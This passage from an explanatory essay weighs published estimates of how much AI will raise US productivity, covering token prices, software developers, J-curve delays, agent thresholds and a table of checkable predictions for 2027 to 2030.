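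A fall of 22% a year compounds to a 12-fold fall over a decade. By Roodman and Bye's measure, the cost of a given level of AI performance fell 13-fold in a single year. Zhu's index fell more slowly, at 40% a year. But firms also pay to connect AI to their systems and check its work, so the share of tasks where AI is cost-effective will probably rise less than it would if token prices were the only cost.

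The higher figure also has a flaw, which probably makes it too high. Aghion and Bunel apply the full 40% saving to every task in their 50%, including those that become worth doing with AI only near the end of the decade. But a firm that does a job by hand for $50 will switch when the full cost of using AI drops just below $50, and at that point it saves almost nothing.

Workers' reports suggest that Acemoglu's total is too low. His first two inputs imply that AI will affect 4.6% of the economy's tasks after ten years. In the Real-Time Population Survey, workers reported that generative AI already assisted 6.3% of all work hours in the second quarter of 2026 and saved 2.2% of all work hours. With a labour share of 57%, that saving would raise TFP by about 1.2%, nearly twice what Acemoglu forecast for the whole decade. People overestimate the time they save, and some of the saved time never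 becomes output. But if even half of the reported saving were real and became output, the economy would already have about the gain that Acemoglu expected by 2034.

The evidence on savings per task is more mixed. In the supplemental appendix to *Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief averaged seven studies and found a 37% improvement. But some of these studies measured time saved and others measured extra output, and the percentages aren't comparable, because doing a task in 40% less time means producing 67% more per hour.

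Newer coding tools have much larger effects on individual tasks. Demirer, Musolff and Yang estimate that the three generations of tools together raised the number of projects by 50% but releases by only 30%. Releasing 30% more software with the same staff cuts the labour cost of each release by 23%. That is close to Acemoglu's 27%, though the 23% covers a developer's whole job, not just the tasks AI does.

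Estimates based on records of how people use AI are higher. *AI Economics* (2026), a personal blog, describes a calculation that puts Claude usage data into the same formula and gets 0.7 to 1.8 points a year. These records may exaggerate the average saving because people probably bring Claude the tasks it does best.

### Research and software

Both 2024 estimates leave out the use of AI in research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this excludes the most important effects, and that wider use of computing-heavy methods in research and development could double productivity growth. At the 2025 rate of TFP growth, that would add 0.8 percentage points a year, more than Aghion and Bunel's central estimate.

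How much of this is realistic depends on the parts of research that AI can't do. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* reports estimates by Ben Jones and co-authors of what would happen if AI did all research work that requires no physical activity. Output in computer science and statistics could rise as much as 15-fold, but in chemistry and biology only three- or fourfold, because someone still has to run the experiments. Aghion and Bunel likewise note that laboratories still have to test the new materials AI systems suggest. Additional research also takes years to lead to products.

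Software engineering is a smaller channel for AI's effect on the economy, but it is easier to measure. *The Macroeconomic Effect of AI* (Blumenfeld, Hazell and colleagues, 2026), a September working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, studies this channel alone. A rough calculation with Hulten's formula, separate from the paper's, shows why the channel matters.

The United States had 2.5 million software developers in February 2026, about 1.6% of all jobs, according to TPRI (2026), a research group at Boston University. If developers earn twice the average wage, their pay comes to about 1.8% of GDP. TPRI cites case studies in which AI raised the software produced per developer by 30%, 50% or more. Gains of 30% to 50% would cut the labour cost of software by 23% to 33%. Multiplying that saving by developers' share of GDP gives a one-off TFP gain of 0.4% to 0.6%. Developers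 alone could therefore produce most of the gain that Acemoglu forecast for the whole economy.

The true figure could be higher because the formula leaves out the benefit of any extra software firms buy when it gets cheaper. Developer jobs have grown by more than 400,000 since ChatGPT's launch, which may be a sign that firms are buying more. The figure could also be lower. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used 300 million records of work at 718 firms and found that gains in coding only partly reached final output. With AI agents, reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

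### What cheaper tokens add

Suppose a task costs $50 in labour. With AI, it costs $1 in tokens and $20 for a person to review the result. A 13-fold fall in token prices then saves only 92 cents of that $21.

Cheaper tokens matter much more when they change how the firm works. Suppose the firm could add a second AI system to check the first, spending $15 on tokens to cut the cost of human review from $20 to $8. A harder task, which also costs $50 by hand, might need $40 in tokens and $20 in human review.

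| Way of doing a $50 task | Cost before the price fall | Cost after the price fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI with full human review | $21.00 | $20.08 |
| AI with automated checks and less review | $24.00 | $9.23 |
| AI on the harder task, with full review | $60.00 | $23.08 |

At the old prices, neither the automated checks nor using AI on the harder task is worthwhile. At the new prices, the checks save the firm almost $11 on the first task, and using AI on the harder task costs less than half as much as doing it by hand. In Hulten's formula, the harder task raises the share of tasks where AI saves money, and the automated checks raise the average saving.

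How far automated checks can replace people is uncertain. EconoTimes describes management professor Ethan Mollick's account of projects done with Claude Fable 5.2. AI systems acting as critics, fact-checkers and judges found errors and proposed fixes, but did not assess whether the finished work was appealing, too long or repetitive, so Mollick had to. If people have to make such judgements on every job, review costs will fall much more slowly than token prices.

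### Shorter or similar delays

AI could raise productivity sooner than electricity or computers did. Power companies had to build generating stations and lines, and offices had to buy computers, but most firms can use AI over their existing internet connections. The price of AI is also falling much faster than the prices of those technologies did. AI can also do some of the work of reorganising a firm, which electric motors could not.

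In 2024, Aghion and Bunel also expected gains within a few years, but they reasoned from electricity, which took about thirty years to raise productivity. They counted from the 1990s, when machine learning replaced older approaches to AI. The forecast depends on that starting date, since counting thirty years from ChatGPT's release would put the gains in 2052.

They also used history to estimate the size of the gain. If AI matched the effect of computers in the United States, it would add 0.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth, and if it matched electricity in Europe, 1.3 points. Annual growth in American output per hour has risen by about 0.8 points since 2019, but the rise began before firms used generative AI widely, so the match is weak support for the method.

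The argument for a longer wait is that cheaper tokens don't remove other obstacles. Firms have to move staff from work that AI does quickly to the work that has become the bottleneck, and few can do that in a month. Auditors are liable for errors in the accounts they sign, however the company prepared them, so they will probably keep checking the figures until courts, insurers and regulators accept less scrutiny. Trust also takes time, because people judge a tool by its record, and new models, which come out every few months, have hardly any.

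Software engineering is the best place to test these arguments, because AI is most capable there and developers adopted it quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, argue that there is already enough evidence to reject the idea that AI will suddenly replace developers once it reaches some level of ability. Record developer employment supports their argument, but it doesn't show that productivity gains must be slow, since cheaper software can raise both output and hiring.

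AI will probably spread faster than computers did, as it already has among workers. The case that each firm will reorganise faster is weaker. Large American firms got the most from computers five to seven years after investing in them, and they probably spent much of that time changing how people worked.

### Agents that need little reorganisation

The comparison with electricity and computers would no longer hold if AI agents could run most of a business. According to EconoTimes, Imas and co-authors distinguish two thresholds. At the first, AI is competent at individual tasks, and wages and prices may change gradually while industries keep much the same structure. At the second, agents can also coordinate as people in a firm do, and employment, wages and market concentration could change abruptly.

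Coordination is a large part of what firms have to rebuild when they adopt a new technology. A new company that used agents for most of its work would have few staff to retrain and no old procedures to replace. It would need little of the hidden investment that causes the dip in the J-curve, and it could take customers from established firms while they reorganised. Physical work and legal responsibility would remain, so the change would probably come first in fields such as software and advertising.

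Forecasters disagree about when such agents might arrive. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, from November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow down. It gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040.

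If the AI Futures Project is right, the J-curve may matter for only a few more years. If Erdil's median date is right, reorganisation would determine what most firms gain from AI for more than a decade. Large firms needed five to seven years to adapt to computers, so the J-curve could run its full course in that time.

### Predictions for 2027 to 2030

The J-curve is a useful forecast only if people can check it before the payoff arrives. Hidden investment must rise by about 0.5% of output every year to lower official TFP growth by half a percentage point. US output is roughly $190,000 per worker, so if an hour of work costs $60, each worker would have to spend about 16 more hours on training and redesign each year than the year before.

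The table gives other tests. All but the last row are inferences from published figures, not forecasts that the researchers themselves have made.

| Date | Prediction | What would count against it | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Executives' figures for revenue and staff imply that AI raised output per worker by about 3% | The implied gain stays below 2% while executives keep reporting large gains | Inference from Baslandze and colleagues |
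| 2027–28 | Time spent on training and redesign rises by about 16 hours per worker each year | Little time spent, or no increase | Inference from the J-curve formula |
| 2028 | At firms that have reorganised code review, releases grow almost as fast as commits | The gap is as wide as in 2025 | Inference from Demirer, Musolff and Yang |
| Mid-2030 | AI assists about 18% of work hours | About 11%, the result of growth at the recent pace | Inference from Aghion and Bunel |
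| 2028–30 | Official TFP growth averages about 1.5% a year | It stays near the 0.8% of 2025 | Inference from Aghion and Bunel |
| End of 2030 | Firms that began reorganising in 2024 are clearly more productive than similar firms that did not | They have no lead | Inference from the history of computers |
| 2032 | AI's contribution to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 points a year | A much larger or earlier peak | Penn Wharton Budget Model's forecast |

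The 18% is AI's share of work in 2030 if that share rises steadily from now on and reaches 30% by 2034, the level Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs imply. If adoption follows an S-shaped curve instead, the 2030 share could differ somewhat even if their forecast is right. The 1.5% is TFP growth in 2025 plus their 0.68 points.

The last row comes from *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a forecasting group at the University of Pennsylvania. The group expects AI to make TFP and GDP 1.5% higher by 2035 and 3.7% higher by 2075. It expects growth then to return almost to its old rate, because AI raises the level of output once and most firms will have adopted it by then.

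National statistics can test only the larger forecasts by 2030. TFP growth fell by 0.7 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, so a few years of data couldn't reveal a contribution of 0.07 or even 0.2 points a year, though a contribution of 2 points a year would be obvious. If official TFP growth stays below 1% until 2030, Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario will have been wrong, but Acemoglu's and Penn Wharton's forecasts could both still be right.

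Two further figures could show earlier whether AI is spreading through the economy. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose tracking the share of national income that goes to AI capital and the rate at which the cost of renting that capital falls. If the cost keeps falling and the income share rises, firms are increasing their use of AI faster than it gets cheaper. If the cost falls but the share stays flat or shrinks, that would suggest firms are not finding enough new uses for cheaper AI. They warn that both figures contain errors, partly because firms that use AI through the cloud rent computing power that other companies own.
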